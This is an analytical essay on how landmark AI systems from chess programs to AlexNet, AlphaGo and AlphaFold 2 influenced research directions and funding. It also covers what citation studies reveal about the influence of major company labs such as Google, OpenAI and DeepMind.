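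A simpler check is to compare dates. A shift that began before the landmark can't be a response to it. Because researchers need months to run experiments and write them up, even papers published soon after the landmark may reflect work that began before it.

### How chess favoured deep search

A test problem can influence research long before any system solves it. AI researchers used to call chess the "drosophila" of their field, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is well suited to the laboratory. The fly's popularity helped research on heredity but left embryology neglected. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), the historian Nathan Ensmenger argues that chess similarly led AI researchers to favour deep search over other methods.

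In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described two ways to program a computer to play chess. A "Type-A" program examines every line of play to a fixed depth, while a "Type-B" program picks out a few promising moves and studies those, much as a strong human player does. Shannon preferred Type-B, but he worked out only Type-A in detail. It used a procedure called minimax:

1. The program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth.
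2. It scores each final position, for example by counting 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen, and subtracting the opponent's pieces.
3. It works backwards through the moves, assuming that it will always choose the highest score and its opponent the lowest.

Suppose one move allows replies that lead to scores of +3 and −5, and another allows replies that lead to 0 and +1. The opponent would choose −5 after the first move and 0 after the second, so the program plays the second.

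In minimax, only the scoring requires much knowledge of chess. The method was also easy to program, and programs using it played better on faster computers. Peter Jennings's Microchess of 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory. Programmers could change the scoring or the list of moves without breaking the rest. In 1958 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw made minimax faster by adding a technique for skipping lines of play that could not affect the choice of move. After a minimax program called Chess 4.0 won the first American computer chess championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned Type-B.

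Progress in computer chess was easy to see because human players already had ratings, tournaments and a standard way to write down games. A programmer could use these to show that this year's program was better than last year's. Researchers working on language or reasoning had nothing comparable. This difference mattered in the 1970s, when the Lighthill report, a critical British review, led to cuts in AI funding.

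But the tournaments rewarded winning, whatever the method. Newell and Simon had wanted a chess program to make good moves for the right reasons, because they were trying to simulate human thought. Later research found that human players rarely look more than one or two moves ahead and rely heavily on recognising patterns. By then, the leading programs were moving towards looking further ahead and relying less on patterns.

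Ensmenger makes a strong case that tournaments narrowed computer chess. His wider claim, that deep search came to dominate mid-century AI research, has less support because he doesn't count papers, grants or staff. He also notes that minimax was very different from the expert systems behind the boom of the early 1980s. Type-B programs may have lost simply because they were worse at chess on the computers of the time.

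Go makes the argument more convincing. Ensmenger suggests that AI might have developed very differently if researchers had chosen Go instead of chess, because Go has too many possible moves for minimax to work well. When DeepMind later worked on Go, it trained a network to pick out promising moves, which is close to what Shannon had wanted Type-B programs to do.

### What Deep Blue's win changed

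Deep Blue was the greatest success of the minimax approach. It had 480 custom chips and examined 200 million positions per second. After it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, IBM took the machine apart.

The win helped end chess's role as AI's main test problem. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, complained in *Science* that year that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing. "We would have some science," he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." Some researchers hoped to learn more from Go, and others wanted to give up games and build machines that act in the physical world.

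But these doubts predate Deep Blue. In 1989 Jonathan Schaeffer and Mikhail Donskoy described the dominance of minimax as AI's "fall from grace". Deep Blue's win probably strengthened their case by achieving the goal that had justified the work on chess. People still kept improving chess programs, whose ratings rose for decades afterward.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, gave computer chess a "second act" a few years after Ensmenger wrote in 2011 that it had none. In *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, Kasparov suggested that people could copy the approach in any field where a machine can generate its own knowledge. The rules of chess were the same as in 1970, but this time the game helped draw attention to learning. A test problem's influence therefore depends partly on what computers can do when researchers take it up.

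### Neural networks before and after 2012

Neural networks overtook symbolic AI in cited publications long before AlexNet. In symbolic AI, programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. For *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) searched a large database of scientific publications for terms typical of each approach, such as "deep learning" for neural networks and "expert system" for symbolic AI. They found 106,278 publications on neural networks and 65,522 on symbolic AI, then traced the ratio of cited publications in the two groups from 1935 to 2005. Symbolic AI gradually took the lead from the early 1960s, and neural networks regained it in the mid-1990s.

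The searches don't show that neural networks were popular among machine learning researchers, because neither list of search terms includes the support vector machine. Many of those researchers preferred this statistical method in the 2000s because it is guaranteed to find the best solution to the mathematical problem used to train it. Neural networks have no such guarantee. In 2007, the NIPS machine learning conference rejected papers by leading neural network researchers, who then held their own meeting at a Vancouver hotel.

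Cardon and colleagues also interviewed three French computer scientists who took part in the revival of neural networks. One said AlexNet stunned computer vision specialists, who saw about ten years of careful work "more or less thrown out the window". He misremembered the error rates slightly but got the gap between them roughly right. Three people from the winning side can explain why the result was hard to ignore, but their interviews can't show how researchers across the field decided what to work on.

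Counts of papers show the later shift more directly. MIT Technology Review tracked the words in the abstracts of all 16,625 papers in the artificial intelligence section of the preprint site arXiv up to November 2018. It found a move towards machine learning in the late 1990s and early 2000s, followed by a rise in neural networks from the early 2010s. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, found that the share of deep learning papers (those using neural networks with many layers) grew quickly in arXiv's computer vision, sound and language sections, with a bump in 2012.

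The timing of that bump makes it weak evidence for AlexNet's influence. AlexNet's developers presented their result in October 2012, which left other researchers less than three months to respond before the year ended, so most of the deep learning papers of 2012 must have come from people who were already working on the subject. The growth in sound and language also points to causes that several fields shared, although researchers in those fields had heard about AlexNet too.

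More data and faster hardware also changed what researchers worked on. In 1988 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, trained a network to read handwriting with 9,298 images of digits from postal codes. ImageNet now holds 14 million images. An interviewee who had worked on speech, handwriting and text told Cardon and colleagues that a "wave of data" had replaced hand-built knowledge in one field after another. In 2009, researchers showed that graphics chips could train a neural network up to 70 times faster.

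AlexNet probably made computer vision change sooner and faster than it would have otherwise, perhaps by a few years. Despite the Swiss traffic sign network's success in 2011, most vision specialists carried on as before until AlexNet beat them in their own contest.

### The hardware lottery

*A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) summarises the computer scientist Sara Hooker's 2020 argument that AI research involves "hardware lotteries", in which an idea's success depends on whether suitable hardware, software and data happen to exist. Many of the main ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could use them on a large scale only in the 2010s, helped by chips made for video games.

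When a method succeeds, investors put money into it, which pays for more data and better computing facilities. Engineers write software for it and design chips that suit its calculations. The method then performs better, partly because of its own merits and partly because of what others have built around it. A landmark system can contribute to this cycle by persuading investors to put in the first large sums.

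Neglected ideas also become harder to evaluate. A fair test might require new chips and years of software work, which few people will fund before the idea has produced results. If a researcher tests the idea on ordinary graphics chips and it scores poorly, it might still do well on chips designed for it.

Hooker's argument explains delays well but is less useful for predicting which methods will succeed. Many methods can run on the same chip, and after one succeeds, it is easy to say that the hardware favoured it. Support vector machines became less popular mainly because they scaled poorly to very large datasets.

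### Language models and reinforcement learning

Language research grew quickly during the 2010s. Liang and colleagues found that the number of papers at language conferences had risen sharply by 2020, whether the authors came from universities, companies or both. Klinger and colleagues found that topics typical of language and vision made up a growing share of AI research on arXiv, while topics typical of symbolic AI declined.

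It is hard to say how much of this growth came from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that other researchers could download and adapt. The growth was part of a longer boom in deep learning, and BERT was itself built on the Transformer. The arXiv data end in August 2020, three months after the GPT-3 paper appeared, so they can't show how GPT-3 or ChatGPT affected research.

Anyone extending these counts past ChatGPT's release would have to separate a paper's subject from its method. A researcher who studied automatic summaries in 2021 might still study them in 2024 but use a large language model to produce them. A simple word count would record a new topic, although only the tool had changed. Other researchers did change subject and began to study the chatbots themselves, including their errors and their effects on students.

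The third trend that MIT Technology Review found in the 16,625 abstracts it analyzed was reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. AlphaGo is the best-known system of this kind, but it doesn't explain the whole trend, because DeepMind had already attracted attention in 2013 with a program that learned to play Atari games.

Two later landmarks would allow a better test. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 but didn't publish a full account of how it trained the model to reason. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with a description of its method, which rewarded the model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems that a computer could check. If papers on this kind of training became much more common between the two releases, the news that it worked was enough to redirect researchers. If most of the rise came after R1, they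 probably needed a published method and a model they could use.

### Has AI research become narrower?

Some critics fear that deep learning's success has drawn researchers away from other approaches they may need later. Klinger and colleagues tested this by measuring the thematic diversity of AI papers on arXiv. They used an algorithm to group words that appear in the same abstracts into 750 topics, then removed 193 topics that were too common or too hard to interpret.

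They then measured diversity in three ways. Balance depends on how evenly papers are spread over topics. One version adds up the squares of the topics' shares, so a high total means that research is concentrated. The Weitzman measure adds up the distances between topics, where topics count as distant if they rarely appear in the same paper, and it ignores how many papers each topic has. The Rao–Stirling measure combines shares and distances:

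diversity = sum over all pairs of topics of (share of topic 1 × share of topic 2 × distance between them)

The table applies all three to invented fields with two topics each. Each pair counts twice, once in each order, and the assumed distance is 0.2 between vision and speech and 0.8 between vision and logic.

| Invented field | Concentration (high = less diverse) | Weitzman | Rao–Stirling |
|---|---|---|---|
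| 50% vision, 50% speech | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 50% vision, 50% logic | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| 98% vision, 2% logic | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.03 |

The last row shows why one measure isn't enough. Logic has almost disappeared from this field, but the Weitzman measure is as high as when logic made up half of it.

In the real data, balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017. Weitzman diversity grew and levelled off earlier. The pattern was broadly similar when the researchers used a different method to find AI papers, a different topic algorithm, or an equal number of papers from each year. In some of these tests, diversity declined slightly in the last years.

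AI research became more diverse soon after AlexNet, as people applied deep learning to many new subjects. The later pause in this trend could reflect narrowing but doesn't establish it. The measures also have trouble detecting whether researchers are converging on the same methods, which is what worries critics, because they count both subjects and methods as topics. If everyone used the same kind of neural network, some on X-rays and others on road traffic, the field could still look diverse. Because the measures mostly depend on each topic's share of research, a neglected topic can also attract more researchers every year and still seem to shrink if the rest of the field grows faster.

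### What companies work on

Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew 1,000 papers with company authors and 1,000 without, all published after 2015, and the company papers were less diverse in topic on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on online advertising, recommendation systems and software for graphics chips. University researchers did relatively more on medical images, health care, and law and ethics.

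A comparison of 188 individual organisations gave weaker results. Companies came out as narrower in all 12 versions of the analysis that used balance or Rao–Stirling diversity, after an adjustment for the number of papers they published, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Two of those three also gave each organisation its own baseline, which makes the effect of being a company hard to isolate because organisations rarely change type.

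The organisations with the narrowest range of research topics included Google, Microsoft, Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. These universities often work with companies, and 60% of company papers had at least one university author. Companies may have drawn their partners towards the same topics through money, data and computing power, or they may have chosen partners who already shared their interests. To find out, someone would have to compare what researchers worked on before and after they began working with a company.

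Companies made only about 10% of all contributions to AI papers, so the narrowness of their own research can't have changed the field's average much. They could still have a large indirect influence through their partnerships and the many researchers who cite their papers.

### AlphaFold 2 and structural biology

AlphaFold 2 offers a better chance of a controlled comparison than AlexNet because it gave some biologists much more new information than others. In July 2021, DeepMind and a European research institute began publishing AlphaFold 2's predicted protein structures in a free database. A biologist working on a protein with a known structure gained little, while one whose protein had no known structure might now have a good prediction of it.

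Proteins with known structures can therefore serve as the comparison group. If AlphaFold 2 redirected biologists, papers on the newly predicted proteins should have become more common relative to papers on the others after July 2021. This comparison assumes that the two groups followed similar trends before then, which may not be true because biologists tend to work out the structures of popular proteins first. Better electron microscopes were also revealing structures that older methods couldn't, so some of any increase might have happened without AlphaFold.

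It is unclear which kinds of work should have increased. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025) treat the choice of what to study as an economic decision, and argue that a deep learning model can justify pursuing an idea by raising the expected value of what scientists would learn or by lowering the expected cost of learning it. AlphaFold 2 makes it cheaper to start designing a drug that fits a particular protein. But if its prediction is reliable, a biologist learns less by determining the same structure in a laboratory. The number of experimental structures could therefore fall even if AlphaFold 2 made biology as a whole more productive. A useful study would count different kinds of work separately.

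### Government programmes after AlphaGo

Governments can react to a landmark much faster than researchers. On 17 March 2016, two days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol in Seoul, the South Korean government announced it would invest 1 trillion won (about $860 million) in AI over five years.

Officials are unlikely to have designed a five-year programme in two days, so much of it was probably already in preparation. The match probably affected when the programme was announced and how much attention it received. It may also have increased the sum, but we can't tell without knowing what budget officials were planning before the match.

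In *“AlphaGo Shock” and AI’s Effect on Korean Society*, Maeng (2018) describes how Korean experts and media used the AlphaGo match. The World Economic Forum had promoted the idea of a "Fourth Industrial Revolution" shortly before the match, and people soon connected the two. Maeng argues that the ambiguity of both "AlphaGo shock" and "Fourth Industrial Revolution" helped people with different aims gain support for their own ideas about AI. A government could therefore present a programme it already wanted as a response to AlphaGo.

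The evidence from China is weaker. In July 2017, two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that led the United States to spend far more on science. Lee knows the Chinese technology industry well, but the comparison is his interpretation and doesn't show how officials reached their decision.

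The State Council had also listed AI among its priorities in July 2015, three months before AlphaGo first played a professional, so AlphaGo can't have started China's official interest in AI. It may have made the plan more ambitious or helped the plan's supporters win arguments inside the government, but only dated drafts of the plan or records of those arguments could show how much difference it made.

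### Is it efficient to concentrate on a proven method?

If a landmark shows that a method works, researchers have good reasons to adopt it. Researchers who share a method can reuse one another's code and compare their results, and an improvement by one group soon helps the rest. Klinger and colleagues accept that some diversity may be a sign of waste, for example when academics keep using an old method because they lack the skills or computers to switch.

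This kind of concentration contributed much to the rise of deep learning, which *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* calls "a triumph for the benchmarking enterprise". Machine learning researchers put their test data online and competed for slightly better scores, although statisticians advised keeping such data locked away so that people couldn't adjust their models to it. The competition worked far better than theory suggested it would. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) agrees that benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning, but the "monoculture" in its title points to the risk that researchers who all pursue the same score will stop asking whether the test measures what matters.

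A choice that makes sense for each laboratory can be bad for the field. Suppose ten laboratories are trying to solve a problem with a proven method that has a 60% chance of success, and each is equally likely to get the credit, so each has a 6% chance of getting it. A laboratory that switched to an untested method would have an independent 5% chance of success, so none has a reason to switch. But if the other nine would still have a 60% chance with the proven method, one laboratory switching would raise the chance that at least one method succeeds from 60% to 62% (1 − 0.4 × 0.95).

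The answer changes if the tenth laboratory still contributes to the proven method. If moving it would reduce that method's chance of success from 60% to 57%, the combined chance after the switch would be only 59%, and the field would do better to keep all ten laboratories on the proven method. The argument for diversity is therefore strongest when a method is so crowded that another laboratory adds almost nothing.

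The example counts only one problem, so it leaves out an important benefit of continuing to work on other methods. For decades, the main algorithm for training neural networks produced few practical results, and the people who kept working on it got little encouragement. Much of the value of their work appeared only once computers were fast enough and datasets were large enough. A funder can't easily tell such an idea from one that will never work.

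Universities still explore other approaches more than companies do. Liang and colleagues measured the novelty of conference papers by how unusual their combinations of references were. In 2020, the median score for purely academic teams was 2.8 times that for purely company teams, and adding academics to a company team did not seem to close the gap. But the best-known American universities cover a fairly narrow range of topics, so smaller institutions with less money and computing power may be doing much of the research on other approaches.

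## What do citation counts show about the influence of the major labs?

Company teams receive more citations per paper than academic teams, though academic teams may write more novel papers. Researchers often treat citations as a measure of influence. By that measure, Google, OpenAI and a few other companies have influenced AI research far more than their share of papers would suggest. The size of their advantage depends heavily on how researchers average citations and which papers they count as a company's. Citation counts also reveal little about why a paper was cited, so they can't show how often authors took a landmark as evidence of rapid progress.

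### Means, medians and the h5-index

A small number of papers receive most of the citations, so the choice of average can greatly change how influential a laboratory appears. Suppose a laboratory publishes 100 papers, of which one receives 15,000 citations and the other 99 receive 10 each. The mean is about 160 citations, while the median (the middle value) is 10. An outlier of this size is realistic, since Google's paper on BERT had more than 15,000 citations by 2021, as Färber and Tampakis report in *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023).

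The mean reflects the famous paper's citations, while the median shows how many citations a typical paper from the laboratory receives. Someone who saw only the mean might assume that most of the laboratory's papers have around 160 citations, but none does.

The h5-index is the largest number h for which a group has published h papers in the past five years with at least h citations each. The laboratory in the example has an h5-index of 10 and would still have that score without its famous paper, so the index is a poor way to detect landmarks. It also tends to rise with the number of papers, which favours large groups.

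Some subfields cite more than others, and older papers have had more time to collect citations. Field normalisation corrects for this by dividing a paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year. A robotics paper with 15 citations scores 3 if the average is 5, while a computer vision paper with 30 citations scores 1.5 if the average is 20. A simpler alternative is to check whether a paper is among the 10% most cited for its year.

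### How large is the companies' advantage?

Klinger and colleagues counted a paper as company research if at least one author worked for a company. In their collection of AI papers on arXiv up to August 2020, those papers had a mean of 26.5 citations and a median of 1, compared with a mean of 13.6 and a median of 0 for the rest. They take the higher median as a sign that a few highly cited papers don't explain the gap, but a difference of one citation is weak evidence for that.

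Company papers might be cited more because they cover more popular topics. To check this, the researchers fitted a Poisson regression, a statistical model for counts, to about 58,000 papers, holding the year and the number of institutions constant. The coefficient for company involvement was 0.90, which means a company paper could expect about 2.5 times (e^0.90) as many citations as a similar paper without a company author. When the model also included detailed topics, the coefficient fell to 0.76, or about 2.1 times as many citations. Popular topics therefore explain only a small part of the advantage. The model doesn't include the authors' reputations or the publicity a paper received, so it can't show that the same paper would have had half as many citations if a university had published it.

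Liang and colleagues distinguished company-only research teams from purely academic and mixed ones. Among AI conference papers from 2015, those by company-only teams were 74% more likely than academic papers to be in the top 10% by citations five years later. In a separate model, the gap between company-only and academic teams in the logarithm of citations shrank by about 30% after adjustments for team size, subfield, year, and the researchers' experience and earlier citations. The last adjustment is debatable because companies may attract citations partly by hiring famous researchers, in which case removing the effect of fame also removes part of the companies' influence.

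*Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (Kotseruba, Papagelis and Tsotsos, 2021) examined 14,686 papers from five leading computer vision conferences between 2010 and 2019. Papers written only by company researchers received an average of 23 citations from other papers in the collection, compared with 10 for academic papers. Company researchers didn't release their code more often than academics, so the study ruled out code release as the reason for the gap.

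It then tested whether authors were copying references from one another. Someone who reads a paper that cites Google's work may go on to cite the same work. The test had three steps:

1. Mark every paper that cites company research, and note when it did so.
2. Count how many of these papers have a citation link to another paper that also cited company research.
3. Shuffle the dates at random, repeat the count, and average the results of 100 shuffles.

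If authors copy references, the true order of events should produce more of these links than a random order, because authors can copy only from papers that already exist. The true order produced slightly more between 2012 and 2014 and after 2017, but not in the other years. Kotseruba and colleagues concluded that copying couldn't explain much of the gap. Their test covered only citations among the five conferences, just over a quarter of those they had extracted, so it could have missed copying elsewhere.

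Mixed teams of academics and company researchers averaged only about 12 citations in this collection. If the study had counted their papers as company research, as Klinger and colleagues did, the company average would have been 13 instead of 23. Companies would then have averaged about 30% more citations than academics, instead of more than twice as many.

### A few companies and a few papers

Färber and Tampakis found the largest gap in these studies when they examined about 77,000 AI papers published in journals and at conferences from 2012 onwards. Papers by company researchers alone had a mean of 84 citations, almost five times the mean of 17 for university papers. Much of this gap was due to Google, which wrote about one in seven of the company papers but received most of their citations. Together with Microsoft and Facebook, it received almost 80%. Without Google's papers, the company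 mean fell to 41. Without all three companies' papers, the mean was 24 and the median was 4, compared with a median of 3 for universities.

At five major AI conferences, the typical company paper was cited no more than the typical university paper. Both groups had a median of 5 citations, although the mean was 80 for companies and 24 for universities. To limit the influence of extreme values, the study also gave each paper between one point (for the bottom half) and six (for the top 1%). Companies still had the higher average, but only by 2.11 points to 1.88.

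Company research doesn't attract more citations in every field. In electrical engineering, company papers averaged slightly fewer citations than university papers. In AI, the two groups had almost the same average for papers from 2012, but company papers from 2015 averaged about 300 citations, compared with 21 for university papers. Companies' advantage in AI appeared as deep learning spread, and it came largely from a few companies with unusually successful papers.

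Cottier and colleagues compared companies with one another, using papers from 2010 to mid-2023. To treat old and new papers more equally, they counted only citations from the year of publication and the next three years.

| Company | Papers | Mean citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 |
| Google, without DeepMind | 10,094 | 43 |
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 |
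| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 |

OpenAI has the highest mean citation count of these six companies but the lowest total, about 20,000. Google and Microsoft have the highest totals. The order changes again with a more direct measure of influence, how often developers use a company's techniques in the largest language models. They used Google's techniques about three times as often as OpenAI's.

The figures for OpenAI are also the least reliable, because a few errors can change the average of a small group. The database had credited OpenAI with a version of the AlexNet paper that a journal published in 2017, when co-author Ilya Sutskever worked at the company. That version had 18,199 citations. The researchers removed it and added 82 papers that the database had not linked to OpenAI, which cut the company's annual citations per author from 163 to 96. Citation counts in another database, Semantic Scholar,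 were 1.9 times as high as the researchers' counts on average, but 4.2 times as high for OpenAI and 3.6 times as high for DeepMind.

### Who wrote the paper and who paid for it

These studies identify company research by where the authors work. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) instead relies mainly on the funders named in a paper's acknowledgements. It covers 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences between 1998 and 2022, and counts a paper as industry-funded if it named a funder that was neither public nor non-profit.

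The same paper can count as industry research under one definition but not the other. A paper from a university team with a small Google grant has industry funding but no company authors. A paper by Google employees may acknowledge no funder and so count as unfunded. In the conference sample, 10% of papers from 2018 to 2022 were classed as industry-funded, while over 40% of the computer vision papers from 2019 had a company author. The two samples cover different fields, but much of the gap probably comes from the difference in definitions.

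| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h5-index | "Highly cited" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4% |
| None stated | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 2% |

The last column contains the best-known finding, but its three percentages use different thresholds for "highly cited." Each percentage is the group's h5-index divided by its number of papers, so an industry-funded paper needed 570 citations to qualify, while a paper with other funding needed 893 and an unfunded paper needed 380.

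This method also makes a small group look better than a large one. Suppose that in each of two groups, 10% of papers have at least 100 citations and 5% have at least 200. The first group has 1,000 papers, so 100 have at least 100 citations and its h5-index is 100, or 10% of its papers. The second has 4,000 papers, so 200 have at least 200 citations and its h5-index is 200, or 5% of its papers. The first group appears twice as successful, although the same share of papers in both groups reached each citation threshold.

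The medians are a fairer comparison. The typical industry-funded paper had about twice as many citations as the typical paper with other funding. This comparison is uncertain because the study doesn't adjust the medians for year or subfield. The table is supposed to cover five years, but its three groups add up to 49,811 papers, the size of the whole collection since 1998. Gnewuch and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and conclude that funding explains 13.3% of the variation. The share explained is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

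Their own measure, the Citation Preference Ratio, compares the citations a group receives with the number it would receive if citations were proportional to papers:

ratio = citations to the group ÷ (all citations × the group's share of papers)

If industry funds 10% of papers and receives 150 of 1,000 citations, its ratio is 1.5, because 10% of the citations would be 100. A ratio of 1 means authors show no preference. Industry-funded papers had passed 1 by 2021, but unfunded papers had a higher ratio than they did until 2022. This is surprising because unfunded papers have by far the lowest mean in the table. If the ratio covered the same papers and citations as the table, it would be about 2.3 for industry-funded papers and 0.4 for unfunded ones. The ratio probably also includes citations to older papers and to work published outside the ten conferences.

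The two definitions lead to opposite conclusions about whether industry papers favour their own kind more than other papers do. Liang and colleagues, who used affiliation, found that company teams favoured citing other company teams, while academic teams showed less preference for their own kind. Gnewuch and colleagues, who used funding, also call industry research insular, because industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers about two percentage points more than average. But papers with other funding, and those with none, favoured their own kind even more.

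The table below lists the four studies that report mean citations for companies and others. The means aren't comparable across studies because the databases and periods differ.

| Study | Papers | Period | What counts as industry | Industry mean ÷ comparison mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klinger and colleagues | about 58,000 in the regression | To August 2020 | Any company author | 1.9 |
| Kotseruba and colleagues | 14,686 | 2010–2019 | Only company authors | 2.3 |
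| Färber and Tampakis | about 77,000 | 2012–2021 | Only company authors | 4.9 |
| Gnewuch and colleagues | 49,811 | 1998–2022 | Company funding | 1.8 (other funding), 6.2 (none) |

### What does a citation mean?

All these averages treat one citation like any other. Disruptiveness is an attempt to learn more by looking at what else the citing papers cite. The usual formula is:

disruptiveness = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

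A paper's disruptiveness is (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C), where A is the number of later papers that cite it but none of the works in its reference list, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only the earlier works. If A is 60 and B and C are each 20, disruptiveness is 40 ÷ 100 = 0.4. A high score suggests that the paper has replaced its predecessors, and a negative one suggests that people use it alongside them.

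Liang and colleagues found that company papers were on average 42% more disruptive than academic papers. They suggest this is because companies often propose new network designs that make older ones obsolete. Citation habits could produce the same result. AlexNet's developers cited a Swiss group that had used a similar approach earlier. Each later paper that cites AlexNet but none of its sources makes AlexNet look more disruptive, even if its design owed a lot to those sources.

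Finding out why authors cite a paper requires reading the sentences that cite it. Four purposes matter here, and the examples are invented.

| Purpose | Example |
|---|---|
| Using a method | "We built our system on the Transformer." |
| Comparing scores | "Our model scores two points higher than BERT." |
| Giving background | "Large language models include GPT-3." |
| Offering proof of rapid progress | "As AlphaGo shows, AI is advancing faster than expected." |

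Researchers have sorted large numbers of citations by purpose, mostly to train software to do the same. *Structural Scaffolds for Citation Intent Classification in Scientific Publications* (2019) introduced SciCite, a set of 11,020 labelled citations from computer science and medicine. Of these, 58% give background, 29% use a method and 13% compare results. In an older set of 1,941 citations from computational linguistics, 51% gave background, 19% used the cited work and 4% extended it. If SciCite's shares applied to a paper with 15,000 citations, only about 4,400 would be for the use of its method. The share is probably higher for a paper like BERT, whose model other researchers could download.

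None of these categories separates the fourth purpose from the others. According to *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (2025), SciCite's background category covers context about a problem, concept, approach or topic, so the sentence about AlphaGo would probably go there. The scheme in *Exploring the applicability of Large Language Models to citation context analysis* (2024) comes closer because it has a separate category for evidence. But evidence can support any kind of claim, and few of those claims concern the pace of AI.

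*Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a study of how scientists adopt foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks), has the same gap. It uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models to sort citations into background, uses and extensions. These categories can help show whether scientists work with a model or only mention it, but not whether they mention it as a sign of rapid progress.

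A suitable study would sample sentences that cite landmark papers. At least two people would independently record whether each sentence makes a claim about what AI can do, how fast it has improved or how fast it will improve. They would do the same for sentences that cite less famous papers from the same years, to find out whether such claims are more common when the cited paper is a landmark.

Even that study would miss arguments in newspapers, blogs and policy documents. Färber and Tampakis looked at some of these through Altmetric, a company that scores the attention research receives online. Company papers had a mean score of 29, compared with 12 for university papers, but both groups had a median of 3. The comparison included only 294 company papers, and a few of them probably raised the mean considerably. The scores were only weakly related to citations, so a paper that scientists often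 cite may be almost unknown to the public.

Many of the most cited AI papers describe tools. Kotseruba and colleagues list widely used network designs and datasets among their top ten. Liang and colleagues mention Adam, a method for training neural networks, and Gnewuch and colleagues mention PyTorch, a software library created by Meta. Researchers cite these papers mainly because they used the tools, so the citations are strong evidence of influence on research practice. But few people outside the field would name Adam as a sign that AI is advancing quickly.

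### The Matthew effect

Papers that already have many citations tend to attract more. Authors find them in other papers' reference lists, and citing a well-known paper is a safe choice. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton named a related pattern the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about more being given to those who already have. He was writing mainly about credit, which tends to go to the more famous scientist when two make similar contributions. Sociologists call the general process cumulative advantage.

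This process can create large differences between equally good papers. Suppose two papers have one citation each, and each new citation goes to one of them with a probability equal to its share of the citations so far. The first new citation is equally likely to go to either paper. Whichever paper gets it then has two of the three citations and a 67% chance of getting the next one. After many citations, there is a 50% chance that one paper has at least three times as many as the other.

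A company's name, a press release or a popular product can draw early attention to its paper. Some of the companies' advantage could therefore come from early attention that led to more citations later. But a better paper also attracts more citations from the start and keeps attracting them, so the final counts fit both explanations. The test in computer vision covers only one form of cumulative advantage, the copying of references between papers. A more direct test would compare papers in which a company and a university published nearly the same idea within a few weeks of each other.

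Reputation also makes it hard to judge whether working with a company helps a university. Klinger and colleagues found that papers from the ten universities that collaborated most with companies had a mean of 23 citations, compared with 10 for papers from universities ranked below 500th. The first group includes Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon, which were famous long before the deep learning boom. Companies may have chosen them for their reputation.

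### Recent papers and a growing field

AI researchers cite recent work most. In Gnewuch and colleagues' data, the largest share of citations went to papers published two years earlier. Industry-funded papers cited work that was 4.8 years old on average, about three months newer than the work unfunded papers cited. This difference is small, though the study's title calls it a "larger recency bias".

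A landmark paper can be cited less often even as its influence grows. Someone who uses a new language model may cite the report on that model and leave out the 2017 Transformer paper, even though the model depends on the Transformer. Once an idea becomes standard textbook material, researchers may stop citing any source for it.

Growth in the number of papers, by contrast, raises the raw citation counts of newer landmarks. Of the AI papers that Klinger and colleagues found on arXiv, 94% appeared after 2012 and 60% after 2018. A landmark from 2017 therefore had far more papers that could cite it in its first few years than one from 1997. Comparing each paper only with others from the same year removes this advantage, but it can't show which of the two landmarks had more influence.

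Citation counts put the newest systems at a disadvantage because citations take time to accumulate. In the regression by Klinger and colleagues, expected citations fell by about 18% with each later year of publication. None of the comparisons between companies and universities includes papers published after 2022, and the comparison among companies ends in mid-2023, so these comparisons can't show how researchers have responded to o1, DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-6 Astra.

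### Landmarks missing from the databases

Citation studies cover only the publications in their databases, and some of the best-known landmarks are missing. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in a blog post, without a research paper. Meta released its report on LLaMA, an influential language model, only as a preprint. Färber and Tampakis included only journal and conference papers, so they would have left out such a report.

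Gnewuch and colleagues used the Scopus database, which didn't contain NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences, so they substituted another conference. The papers on the Transformer and GPT-3 both appeared at NeurIPS, so the study's comparison of industry-funded and other papers leaves out two of the best-known landmarks from company laboratories.

References to unpublished work can also disappear during data processing. Kotseruba and colleagues identified papers by their DOI, a permanent code that publishers assign to documents. Nearly 10% of the references they collected had no DOI in the database. Some had errors in their titles, but others were to software, technical reports, blogs and preprints, which laboratories often use to announce new systems.

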